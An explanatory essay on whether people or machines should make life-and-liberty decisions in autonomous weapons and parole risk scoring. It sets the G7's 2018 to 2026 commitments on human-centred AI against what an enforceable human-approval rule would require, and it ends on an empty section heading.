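# Human control over high-stakes AI decisions in weapons and justice, and the G7's commitment to human-centred AI

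## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person, not a machine, must make or approve a consequential decision. Such rules matter most where a mistake costs someone their life or liberty, so the debate often focuses on weapons and criminal justice. Pope Francis discussed both on 14 June 2024 in a speech on artificial intelligence to the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of rich democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He was the first pope to address the forum, according to Tulloch's Vatican News report, *Pope to G7*.

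His first example was the lethal autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks people without further human intervention. In the full text, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he urged governments to reconsider such weapons and ultimately ban them. His second example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It uses the offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment to estimate how likely the prisoner is to commit the same crime again. Francis warned that it may also draw on ethnic origin, schooling and credit rating, but he did not ask for a ban on it. The leaders may not have heard this passage. Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) attributes it to his written text, and he read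 only part of that text aloud because of time limits. The full text went into the official record.

Both examples rest on a distinction between choosing and deciding. Francis argued that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also decide, he said, by using practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) to evaluate what is at stake. For example, a parking fine that a prisoner failed to pay years ago can count against him in the program's estimate, although he may have changed since. A judge can notice that change even if the program has no category for it.

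In the home-confinement case, the judge still signs the order, but Francis worried that the method "sometimes risks de facto delegating to a machine the last word" on a person's future. This is a harder problem than the weapon because the order itself doesn't show when this has happened. The distinction between choice and decision gives a reason for wanting a person there, but no way to tell whether the person who signed decided anything.

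### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary is older than the current technology. "The loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, settles on an action and carries it out. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article by a US Army lawyer, traces the phrase to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch published a three-way version for weapons in 2012, and the same scheme works for courts:

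- A human is **in the loop** when the system cannot act until a person approves the particular decision.
- A human is **on the loop** when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- A human is **out of the loop** when the system acts and nobody approves the particular decision or stands ready to stop it.

A second distinction, between decision-support and autonomous systems, partly overlaps with this one. A decision-support system recommends, ranks or scores, and a person formally decides, while an autonomous system carries out the action itself. Decision support therefore always has a human in the loop, at least nominally. Autonomous systems can have one too. For example, a missile may need a person's approval before launch but then carry out the strike itself.

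Guided missiles are the standard military example of a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), written for members of the US Congress, classes "fire and forget" missiles this way because they engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The nearest example of a human on the loop in DiNapoli's article is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a crewed one. The pilot "calls plays" and the jet's software works out how to carry them out. This placement is contestable, since Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

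There are now reports from the war in Ukraine of weapons with no human in the loop, but the evidence is thin. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes one Ukrainian drone developer's claim, which surfaced in June 2026, that ten drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders inferred from the wreckage that it had guided itself, because it had a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna for an operator's signal.

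In the courts, the best-documented human-in-the-loop case is RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* stresses that professionals make the final decision and can disagree with the result. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge typically receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, according to Euronews (2024).

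German debt collection is an example of an out-of-the-loop process. In most German states, when a creditor asks a court for a payment order, a computer checks the application and handles all further dealings with the parties. Thirteen of the sixteen states have adopted this standardised procedure since 1982, according to Šijanski and Barber. The software follows fixed rules and is not AI. The lack of human involvement is tolerable largely because the computer decides so little. According to a brochure from the University of Maribor, the court checks only whether the application meets the formal requirements, and the debtor has two weeks to object. An objection stops the process from outside, which is different from an official watching over it.

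Courts with a human on the loop are hard to find, but a hypothetical case shows how one might work. Suppose that at noon each day a program released every prisoner it rated as low risk, and that a judge saw the list that morning and could strike names off. The judge might be able to supervise the releases properly if the list held four names but not if it held four hundred, yet would be described as "on the loop" either way. In military systems, the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* points out, events will often move too fast for a well-judged intervention, and network delay makes this worse when the supervisor is far away.

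### Which loop?

All of these labels depend on what counts as the loop. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile on radar and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates an intercept. The same missile has a human in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the guidance to the target.

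The same ambiguity applies to much older weapons. Some people call naval and anti-tank mines fully autonomous because they select and engage their targets with no operator present. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* rejects that description because human programmers defined in advance the acoustic signatures the mines respond to.

Governments can use this room for interpretation, sometimes openly. US policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) states that this is not a human-in-the-loop requirement. A person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

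DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should drop the loop altogether and adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard. Roughly, this means control by a person who understands the decision, has the time and authority to change it, and can be held to account for it. He is right that the loop makes a poor standard, but it is still useful as a description if the drafter names the decision in question. DiNapoli grants that the idea may suit isolated and well-defined decisions. "An officer must approve each individual target before release" identifies the decision, whereas "A human must be in the loop for strikes" leaves open whether the human approves the mission, the area, the type of target or the individual target.

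### Approval on paper

Naming the decision that needs a human does not settle whether that person does more than confirm it. DiNapoli's example is the US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, a gun that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming shells. A human operator certifies the target, so the system formally has a human in the loop, but the operator has very little time to do so. A former operator described the job as pressing a button that authorises the weapon to track, target and destroy the projectile, and thought this was close to the limit of what people can react to. One can defend this arrangement by pointing to how well the gun works and to its target, a shell that would otherwise land, but the operator's button press adds very little to that defence.

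Three law professors whom DiNapoli cites, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, list nine roles that a human in the loop may play. These include correcting errors, absorbing blame and preserving a human job, which they call the "warm body" role. A person in any of the nine roles satisfies a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

Confirmation is harder to recognise in an office, where people have more than a few seconds to decide. About 750 people work with RisCanvi every day, and roughly a hundred of them are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told AlgorithmWatch that the result guides the decision but doesn't dictate it. He also said that the validators' conclusion matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases.

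That figure doesn't prove that validators rubber-stamp the program's answers. It is an official's estimate, and because validators and the program work from the same interviews, two competent assessments would often agree anyway. To judge the program's influence, one would need to know how often validators would have reached the same level without seeing its answer. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence. In its experiments with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, people predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison, then could revise their predictions after seeing the algorithm's. They moved towards the algorithm, and their predictions became somewhat more accurate. So deference can improve results, but the agreement in Catalonia is probably not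 all independent.

A high match rate also does not show that the reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. An outside researcher who examined official data from 2014 found that more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. That is roughly what one should expect when most released prisoners do not reoffend, and he judged the tool no worse in this respect than its best-known rivals. The Catalan authorities have since adjusted the cut-off points to reduce such errors.

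By the time the judge reads the parole report, the score has passed through a validator and into the prison's own assessment. A researcher writing for ICREA (2024), a Catalan research institution, called the tool the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition, but noted that it makes no decisions autonomously. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very difficult to appeal against the algorithm's output, because judges hold that the prison administration makes the actual decision. Human involvement that is supposed to protect prisoners from the algorithm therefore makes its output harder for them to challenge.

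### What the G7 is

Francis told the G7 that it was up to politics to create the conditions for good use of AI. The G7 can do this only indirectly. It brings together the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union attends every summit but never holds the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026). France started the forum after the first oil crisis, with a summit of six countries at Rambouillet in 1975, and Canada joined a year later. The presidency changes hands every January. Italy held it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027.

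The country presiding over the G7 sets the priorities, hosts the summit and provides the staff and money. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. It also has no founding treaty to bind its members and no court to hear complaints. A summit produces a text that all the leaders have agreed, usually a communiqué. The June 2024 communiqué included commitments on judges and on military AI under the heading of "human-centred" AI, a label for AI that serves people and respects their rights.

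The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* describes G7 decisions as not legally binding but of considerable political impact, since other countries and international organisations look to them. The French ministry credits the forum with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. But a prisoner cannot rely on a communiqué in court, and the G7 has no permanent office to check whether promises were kept after the presidency changes.

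### Soft law and enforceable duties

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for commitments of this kind, which states or companies announce but no court or regulator can enforce. An enforceable duty specifies who must act, what they must do and to what standard, what evidence shows that they did it, who checks, and what remedy follows if they did not.

The promise that "AI will support judges and never replace them" addresses the second question only vaguely and leaves the other five unanswered. A hypothetical rule on early release shows what full answers could look like.

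| Question | Answer in the invented rule |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The judge who signs the release order |
| What must they do? | Read the file and record a provisional view before opening the risk score |
| To what standard? | Give written reasons that address the prisoner's own circumstances as well as the score |
| Shown by what evidence? | A time-stamped record of the provisional view, the score and the final order |
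| Checked by whom? | An appeal court in individual cases, and an outside auditor across all of them |
| With what remedy? | The appeal court cancels the order and a different judge hears the case again |

This requirement is specific enough that one could dispute every line of it, and a prisoner's lawyer could establish whether the judge had complied. One could object, for instance, that a judge might stick stubbornly to a provisional view and ignore a score that happened to be right.

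The US military is an example of what happens when the answers are missing. In 2021 the Pentagon sent out a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring of the technology. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

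Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets were "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction. The division that helps teach staff about them had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon define the responsible office's duties more clearly and deal with the understaffing, and the Pentagon agreed. The review did provide a check, but a project team that disregarded the tenets had broken no rule, and an auditor's recommendation does not oblige a team to stop work.

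## What the G7 has committed itself to

Only one sentence in the G7's texts on AI from 2018 to 2026 comes close to a human-in-the-loop requirement, and it concerns judges. The leaders adopted it in 2024 but did not include it in their 2025 AI statement or in the paragraph on AI that they agreed in 2026.

### From Charlevoix to Hiroshima

G7 leaders first dealt with AI at length in June 2018, at Charlevoix in Quebec. Davies (2024), in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, counts 24 AI commitments at that summit. In the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, the leaders promised first to try to promote human-centric AI and the commercial adoption of AI. Much of the rest deals with privacy, research, training and small firms. The leaders did not say that any particular decision had to be made by a person.

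The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in May 2019 and revised in May 2024, are worded more precisely than the G7's commitments. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies, including all seven G7 countries. The Principles are a recommendation, so they do not legally bind the governments that sign up to them. They apply to "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. This covers both a court service that buys a risk tool and the company that built it.

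Under the 2019 version, AI actors should put in place safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and the state of the art. In 2024 the OECD changed the example to "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that the safeguards should also address misuse. The new phrase is broader and arguably weaker. "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, whereas a person can exercise oversight by watching a system and being able to stop it, without deciding any particular case. Neither version requires a human in the loop, because "such as" makes human control one possible safeguard among several, and the reference to context leaves the operator to judge when it is needed.

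The 2024 revision also added that if a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that it can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". This addresses systems that have gone wrong. Judges often override a risk score for a different reason. The program may be working as designed, but the judge may know something about the prisoner that it doesn't take into account. A prison service could satisfy the OECD's sentence by having a way to shut the program down, even if judges couldn't use it.

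The OECD also wants people adversely affected by a system to get enough information to challenge its output, which prisoners in Catalonia find very difficult to do. The OECD does not say who should hear the challenge.

The G7 produced its own rules in October 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process that Japan had started during its presidency. They consist of eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that sets out more detailed actions. Both are voluntary and apply to organisations that develop advanced AI systems, such as the large models behind chatbots. Under them, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, guard against theft and tampering, and help users recognise AI-generated content. In December the G7's digital ministers extended the principles to other AI actors where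 they apply, and added a twelfth on responsible use.

None of the eleven actions specifies who must approve decisions once a customer is using the system. A developer could carry out all of them and then sell its model to a ministry that lets the model refuse parole without human approval. A critic could object that the code's introduction tells developers not to deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to human rights. But the ministry could answer that objection by pointing to a low error rate or a good appeals procedure, without requiring a person to approve each refusal.

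### The two passages of 2024

The sentence on judges first appeared in the G7's *Venice Declaration* (2024), which the justice ministers issued on 10 May. They had just set up the Venice Justice Group to coordinate their work, and they gave it a list of five "global challenges". The first three were the promotion of the rule of law, the use of AI in the justice sector and the digitalisation of court services. The item on AI includes, in a subordinate clause, the rule that AI must not interfere with judges' decisions. The ministers intended, in line with their respective systems, "to consider as appropriate to support tackling" the five challenges through cooperation, technical assistance and the exchange of good practice.

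In June, the leaders repeated the clause almost word for word in the communiqué of the Apulia summit at Borgo Egnazia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that this communiqué "largely reflected" Pope Francis's concerns. That description is fair about judges, although the ministers had settled the wording five weeks before he spoke. It overstates the agreement on weapons, since Francis wanted governments to eventually ban lethal autonomous weapons and the leaders did not mention a ban.

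The passages on weapons and justice are both on page 23 of the G7 communiqué. On justice, the G7 leaders "recognize" that the use of AI "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges" or with their independence. This is worded as a prohibition, with no exceptions and no qualifier such as "as appropriate". But the leaders only acknowledge the rule, and do not undertake to pass a law, instruct a ministry or withdraw a tool. The rule also applies to "the use of AI systems" rather than to a person or institution, so it is unclear who would be breaking it if AI did interfere.

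The scope of the prohibition depends on what counts as interference. On a narrow reading, AI interferes with a judge's decision-making power only if it takes the power away, for example under a statute that releases every prisoner with a low risk score. A score that merely advises the judge would be acceptable, even if the judge followed it every time. On a broad reading, anything that steers the judge interferes, so the prohibition would rule out risk scores and perhaps even a search engine that ranks earlier judgments. The word "power" favours the narrow reading, since a judge who never departs from the score still has the power to do so. On that reading, the prohibition would not cover Francis's worry about who really has the last word.

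Even on the narrow reading, the reference to judicial independence adds a requirement. Independence is usually taken to mean that nobody, and especially not the government, may pressure a judge over a case. A justice ministry would violate it by promoting judges according to how often they agreed with the software, even if the software only gave advice.

The sentence also protects only judges. The leaders did not mention prison staff, parole boards, prosecutors or the police. With a tool like Catalonia's RisCanvi, prison staff make much of the decision before a judge sees the file.

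In the passage on military AI, the leaders recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" but did not use the word "must". They welcomed the states that had endorsed two political texts on military AI, the US-led Political Declaration and the REAIM Call to Action, and encouraged others to join them. They did not say who should write the framework, by when, or whether it should be binding. They mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor human control, so a government could deploy an autonomous weapon and still comply with the passage, provided it used the weapon lawfully.

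The military passage is more exact in one respect, though, because it names a standard. Military AI should comply with international law, "particularly international humanitarian law", which protects civilians and restricts how armies may fight. That law already binds states, so the leaders created no new duty. But a military lawyer can work out what it requires from treaties, manuals and court judgments, while no comparable sources exist for the word "interfere" in the other passage.

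In the same communiqué, the leaders were more concrete about AI in the workplace, where they announced an action plan and asked the labour ministers to write it. In the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), the promise that volunteers and students followed up under the heading of AI also comes from this passage and concerns equal opportunities at work.

### What happened to the two passages afterwards

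At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders issued a separate statement on AI. They start from "the potential of a human-centric approach" to AI to increase prosperity, and promise to speed up its adoption in government and small firms, address its energy demand, and help developing countries gain access to it. The statement doesn't mention judges, and the closest it comes to military use is the wish for AI that "promotes our national security". The leaders wanted faster adoption in the public sector "while respecting human rights and privacy". This includes courts, but the limit on their use of AI is in the 2024 text.

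Length may partly explain this. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts 19,795 words in the single Apulia communiqué and 6,140 in the nine documents from Kananaskis. Shorter texts have less room for single-sentence topics, and an old commitment doesn't lapse because a later summit fails to repeat it. But the leaders did not cut AI. They devoted 2,157 words to digital matters in 2025, the highest figure in the count given in G7 France: The Évian Summit's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*. The AI statement also refers back to the 2024 promises on small firms and decent work, but omits those on judges and the military.

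The G7 digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and declared that AI "with human-centric approach serves as a foundation for accelerating innovation, trust, and adoption". They also wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to risk. The risks they listed were design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and misuse for breaking into computers or developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. They did not list the risk that an official relies too heavily on a system that works roughly as intended. They also did not mention courts or armies, but this is weaker evidence than the leaders' silence, since digital ministers are in charge of neither.

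G7 leaders adopted nine texts at Evian in June 2026. Emmanuel Macron (2026), the French president, read out their titles at his closing press conference, and none of the texts was specifically about AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss how frontier models, the most capable AI systems, could affect the financial system, productivity and jobs. They also ask the G7's cyber experts to share information.

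The statement on geopolitical issues was the obvious place to mention military AI, but Kirton's breakdown of it lists only Ukraine, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. He found few commitments on AI across the nine texts. The Y7 (2026), the G7's official youth group, had already asked the leaders in May for an international framework on the civil and military uses of AI.

The leaders' discussions on AI at Evian were largely about access. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government restricted Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds. Accounts of the order differ. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) says that the government told Anthropic to suspend two models and that the company shut them down worldwide. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, says President Trump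 told Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and Kirton writes of export controls. Whatever the exact order, the other six countries had learned that the US could cut off their access without notice.

The leaders therefore discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which other countries or companies could use the American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Macron also announced work on a platform through which democracies would set common standards for frontier models, with a ministerial meeting planned for September. He wanted to keep the models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity. Such limits control who may use a model, but a legitimate user, including a trusted partner, could still apply it to a prisoner or a target with no human in the loop.

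A change of American president probably explains part of the shift. Joe Biden represented the United States at Apulia, and Donald Trump has since. Kirton reports that some commentators think the other leaders at Evian kept to a narrow range of issues close to Trump's priorities. But the models' growing hacking abilities would probably have pushed security up the agenda under any president.

### The six questions put to each text

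The questions that define an enforceable duty make the texts easier to compare. The table lists the promise in each text that comes closest to human control over a decision. The last three contain no such promise, so the table lists their main promise on AI instead.

| Text | Who must act? | What must they do? | To what standard? | Shown by what evidence? | Checked by whom? | With what remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
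| Charlevoix vision (2018) | G7 governments | Endeavour to promote human-centric AI | None | None | Nobody | None |
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI | Provide safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight | Appropriate to the context | Traceable data and decisions | The OECD, by general reviews only | People may challenge an output, but before no named body |
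| Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers of advanced AI | Find and reduce risks | In proportion to the risk | Developers' own public reports | Nobody with power to enforce | None |
| Venice and Apulia on judges (2024) | Not stated | Avoid interfering with judges' power to decide | "Must not", with "interfere" undefined | None | Nobody | None |
| Apulia on military AI (2024) | States, by encouragement | Endorse two political texts and use AI responsibly | International law, especially humanitarian law | None | Nobody | None |
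| Kananaskis statement (2025) | G7 governments | Speed up adoption of AI in the public sector | Respect for human rights and privacy | None for individual decisions | Nobody | None |
| Paris declaration (2026) | Digital ministers | Promote secure AI and its adoption | "Secure, responsible and trustworthy" | Developers' voluntary reports | Nobody with power to enforce | None |
| Evian growth statement (2026) | Finance ministers, central bank governors and cyber experts | Discuss risks and share information | "As appropriate" for the cyber experts | None | Nobody | None |

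The last column is unsurprising for soft law. The gaps in the first two columns are harder to excuse, because an unenforceable text can still specify who should do what. At Kananaskis the leaders told the relevant ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. They could have given their justice ministers a similar task, such as publishing a list of the risk tools their courts use and how often judges depart from each. No court could have enforced this, but anyone could have checked whether the ministers had published the list.

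### What "human-centred" commits a state to

A government that has committed itself to human-centred AI would contradict its own declarations if it used AI to discriminate against a minority or to silence lawful criticism. If it accepts the OECD's version, it has also agreed that the safeguards should include human agency and oversight. These commitments don't specify which decisions a person must make, or whether that person must approve each one beforehand.

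A decision process can be human-centred without having a human in the loop, and vice versa. In Germany's automated payment-order procedure, nobody at the court approves individual orders. One could still call it human-centred, since creditors get a quick and cheap procedure and debtors can stop it with an objection. A parole office in which an official signs every recommendation unread has a human in the loop, but it does little for the prisoner. A government could argue that full automation is the human-centred choice if its software makes fewer mistakes than its officials. Critics would find no clear answer to this argument in the G7 texts, except where judges are concerned.

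At Apulia in 2024, the leaders applied the label to a "human-centered" digital transformation that "underpins economic growth" and to the "human-centric" AI that workers should learn to use. Neither term occurs in the passages on judges and military AI. In 2025 the leaders applied the label to an approach that makes countries richer, and in 2026 their ministers applied it to a foundation for faster adoption. The label was already paired with adoption at Charlevoix, but the later texts dropped the specific limit that had accompanied it in 2024. The sentence on judges or the OECD's wording on oversight is therefore a better basis for a human-approval rule than the label.

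### Why governments prefer flexible wording

The reason G7 governments give most openly is that their legal systems differ. In 2023 the leaders wanted work on common AI standards to respect legally binding frameworks, according to a summary by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. They accepted that "approaches and policy instruments" for trustworthy AI could vary between members, and repeated this at the Apulia summit. The European Union regulates AI by statute, while other members have relied more on voluntary commitments, so a text that all members can sign has to allow both approaches.

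This is a good reason to let each country choose its own instrument, but a weaker reason to leave the result open, because governments can agree on an outcome and reach it in different ways. For example, the G7 could agree that no prisoner should stay in prison because of a score that a judge has not independently considered. One country could put that into a statute and another into guidance for judges.

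Governments also point to the pace of change. *G7 and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by CAIDP, a policy centre in Washington, includes an extract from the Hiroshima communiqué in which the leaders concede that the governance of digital technology "has not necessarily kept pace" with its development. A detailed rule may be out of date before anyone applies it, and the leaders also worried that strict or conflicting rules would hold back innovation. This argument has some force against rules that describe the technology, such as a list of required safety tests, but less against rules that describe the decision. A rule on who signs a release order still applies when a court replaces its software with a newer model.

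A better argument for flexibility is that a single rule for every decision would be a bad one. If the G7 had required human approval of each target, the requirement would have applied to guns that shoot down incoming shells as well as drones that attack people. But this argument supports distinguishing between decisions, which the G7 texts don't do either.

On the military side, governments may fear losing an advantage if they give up autonomy in weapons and a rival doesn't, a motive they are less keen to state. The T7 (2024), a network of think tanks that advises the G7, warned in a policy brief that hype around military AI may make states less willing to regulate it meaningfully or to agree on ways of verifying compliance. Such reluctance would fit the difference between the two Apulia passages, because a government loses nothing to a rival by keeping its judges in charge.

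## Choosing which decisions need a human

If different decisions need different rules, a rule-maker has four main options for each. It can forbid a machine from making the decision, require a person to approve each case, let the machine act while a person supervises, or let the machine act alone and give anyone affected the right to appeal to a person.

A ban is the easiest of the four to check, because an inspector only has to find the software in use, not work out whether the official overseeing it was paying attention. But a ban also loses the software's benefits, so it suits decisions where those are small or where delegation is wrong in itself. How much a ban covers depends on its wording, as with the G7's rule against interfering with judges.

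Case-by-case approval keeps the benefit of using AI while putting a person between the machine's output and its effect. This matters most when the effect is irreversible. But every case takes up a reviewer's time. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, one reviewer can do 24 in an eight-hour day. An office that gives her 200 cases a day has in practice abandoned the review, even if she signs all of them.

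Supervised automation takes less human time than approving each decision because the supervisor only steps in when something looks wrong. It works if the supervisor can see failures in time to react. With the US Army's anti-shell gun, for example, an operator who switches the system off when a friendly aircraft approaches is probably more useful than one who confirms each incoming shell as a target.

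A right of appeal directs human attention to cases where somebody suspects a mistake, as in Germany's automated payment-order procedure. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution recognising the importance of timely human review on request when automated decisions could significantly affect people's fundamental rights. However, an appeal cannot help someone a weapon has already killed, and a prisoner who wins one has still lost the months it took. Appeals also miss errors in the applicant's favour, such as a mistaken release, because the person who benefits has no reason to appeal.

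The choice therefore depends partly on speed, cost and reversibility. It also depends on three moral arguments, about dignity, responsibility and accuracy, which often support different options.

### Dignity

According to the dignity argument, a machine wrongs the person it kills or sentences even if the result is correct. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that a person should deliberate before using lethal force and take moral responsibility for the death. He later added that someone facing a machine has no one whose humanity they can appeal to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, argued in 2018 that it matters whether a person dies and also how, including how the decision was made.

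Pope Francis made a broader claim in the text that the Holy See Press Office published. He said that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", because people who depend on the choices of machines can no longer decide about their own lives. This is a better objection to a society run by software than to a parole program, where either a judge or a machine decides whether a prisoner gets home confinement, not the prisoner. In court, the argument has to rest on the judge's duty to consider the prisoner as someone who may have changed.

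One reply is that people in war have never received this kind of consideration. An artillery crew that shells a trench kills soldiers nobody has considered individually, and a soldier who shoots out of hatred hardly respects his victim's dignity. Most people would also rather survive because of a machine's decision than die because of a human's. Defenders of the argument can answer that the crew at least chose to attack that trench at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack someone nobody had in mind. This difference is real, but it supports tight limits on where and when a weapon may operate about as well as it supports human approval of each target.

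The argument is stronger in court, where the prisoner can speak and the judge has time to listen. A right to be heard means little unless the listener can be persuaded. The argument is also stronger against software that keeps someone in prison than against software that lets him out. A rule-maker who accepts it could allow software to grant releases but require a judge for every refusal. But the judge would know that the software had not approved anyone on her list for release, and might hold this against them.

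### Responsibility

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People usually deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either of them.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The officer who launched it did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

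Critics reply that the officer is responsible for launching a weapon she couldn't predict. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. An officer who knows this and still launches the weapon over a town has acted recklessly and can be blamed for that. The reply is weaker when the weapon had a good record and she had every reason to trust it, because the launch was then reasonable and there is still nobody to blame for the death. But human soldiers also make reasonable mistakes that kill people, and few conclude that armies should stop using soldiers.

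The law can also assign responsibility in advance. For example, a state could promise compensation for every unlawful death and name a commander who must account for each launch. This would help victims and give armies a reason to be careful. But it would not show that anyone was morally guilty, so Sparrow's objection would remain for those who think guilt is what matters.

The responsibility argument supports human approval only if the person approving has real control over the outcome. Giving an operator a second or two to press a button gives the public someone to blame, but it doesn't make the blame any fairer. The argument also doesn't apply to every program. If a parole score comes from a fixed table of points, the results are fully predictable, and the officials who adopted the table can answer for them.

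### Accuracy

The accuracy argument is that where machines make fewer mistakes than people, requiring a human to decide means more people wrongly lose their lives or liberty. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made this argument about weapons since the 2000s. He says a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target, and it doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge. He claims only that robots could eventually behave better than human soldiers, some of whom commit atrocities, not that they would be perfect.

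For courts, the argument draws on research that began with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions from a formula or statistical rule. The formulas and rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. Some researchers make similar claims about bail.

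A human reviewer can make a program's decisions less accurate. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer overrides 100 of the decisions and is right 40 times. She has corrected 40 errors and added 60, so there are now 100 errors instead of 80. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of a related mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both. The pair may instead combine the weaknesses, for example if the person defers to the machine in unusual cases, where it is least reliable, and overrides it in ordinary ones.

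The accuracy argument depends on evidence that is often missing. Arkin's claim is about what future weapons could do, and a good result on a test range doesn't show how a weapon will perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. Criminal justice records show whether released prisoners reoffended, but not whether the others would have if released. A program used across a whole country can also repeat the same mistake in many more cases than one bad judge decides.

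In court, a program may estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending more accurately than a judge, but it can't establish whether a 30% risk, for example, is too high to release him. That depends on how one weighs his liberty against the safety of others. A legislature could set a cut-off in advance, but this would still be a human decision, made earlier and applied to everyone. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to show judges a well-tested score, but a weaker reason to let the score determine who is released.

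By contrast, the accuracy argument is hard to reject for the anti-shell gun, because hardly anyone disputes what the gun should do and testers can measure how often it hits. The dignity argument doesn't apply to the gun, because it fires at shells, not people.

### How Canada sorts decisions

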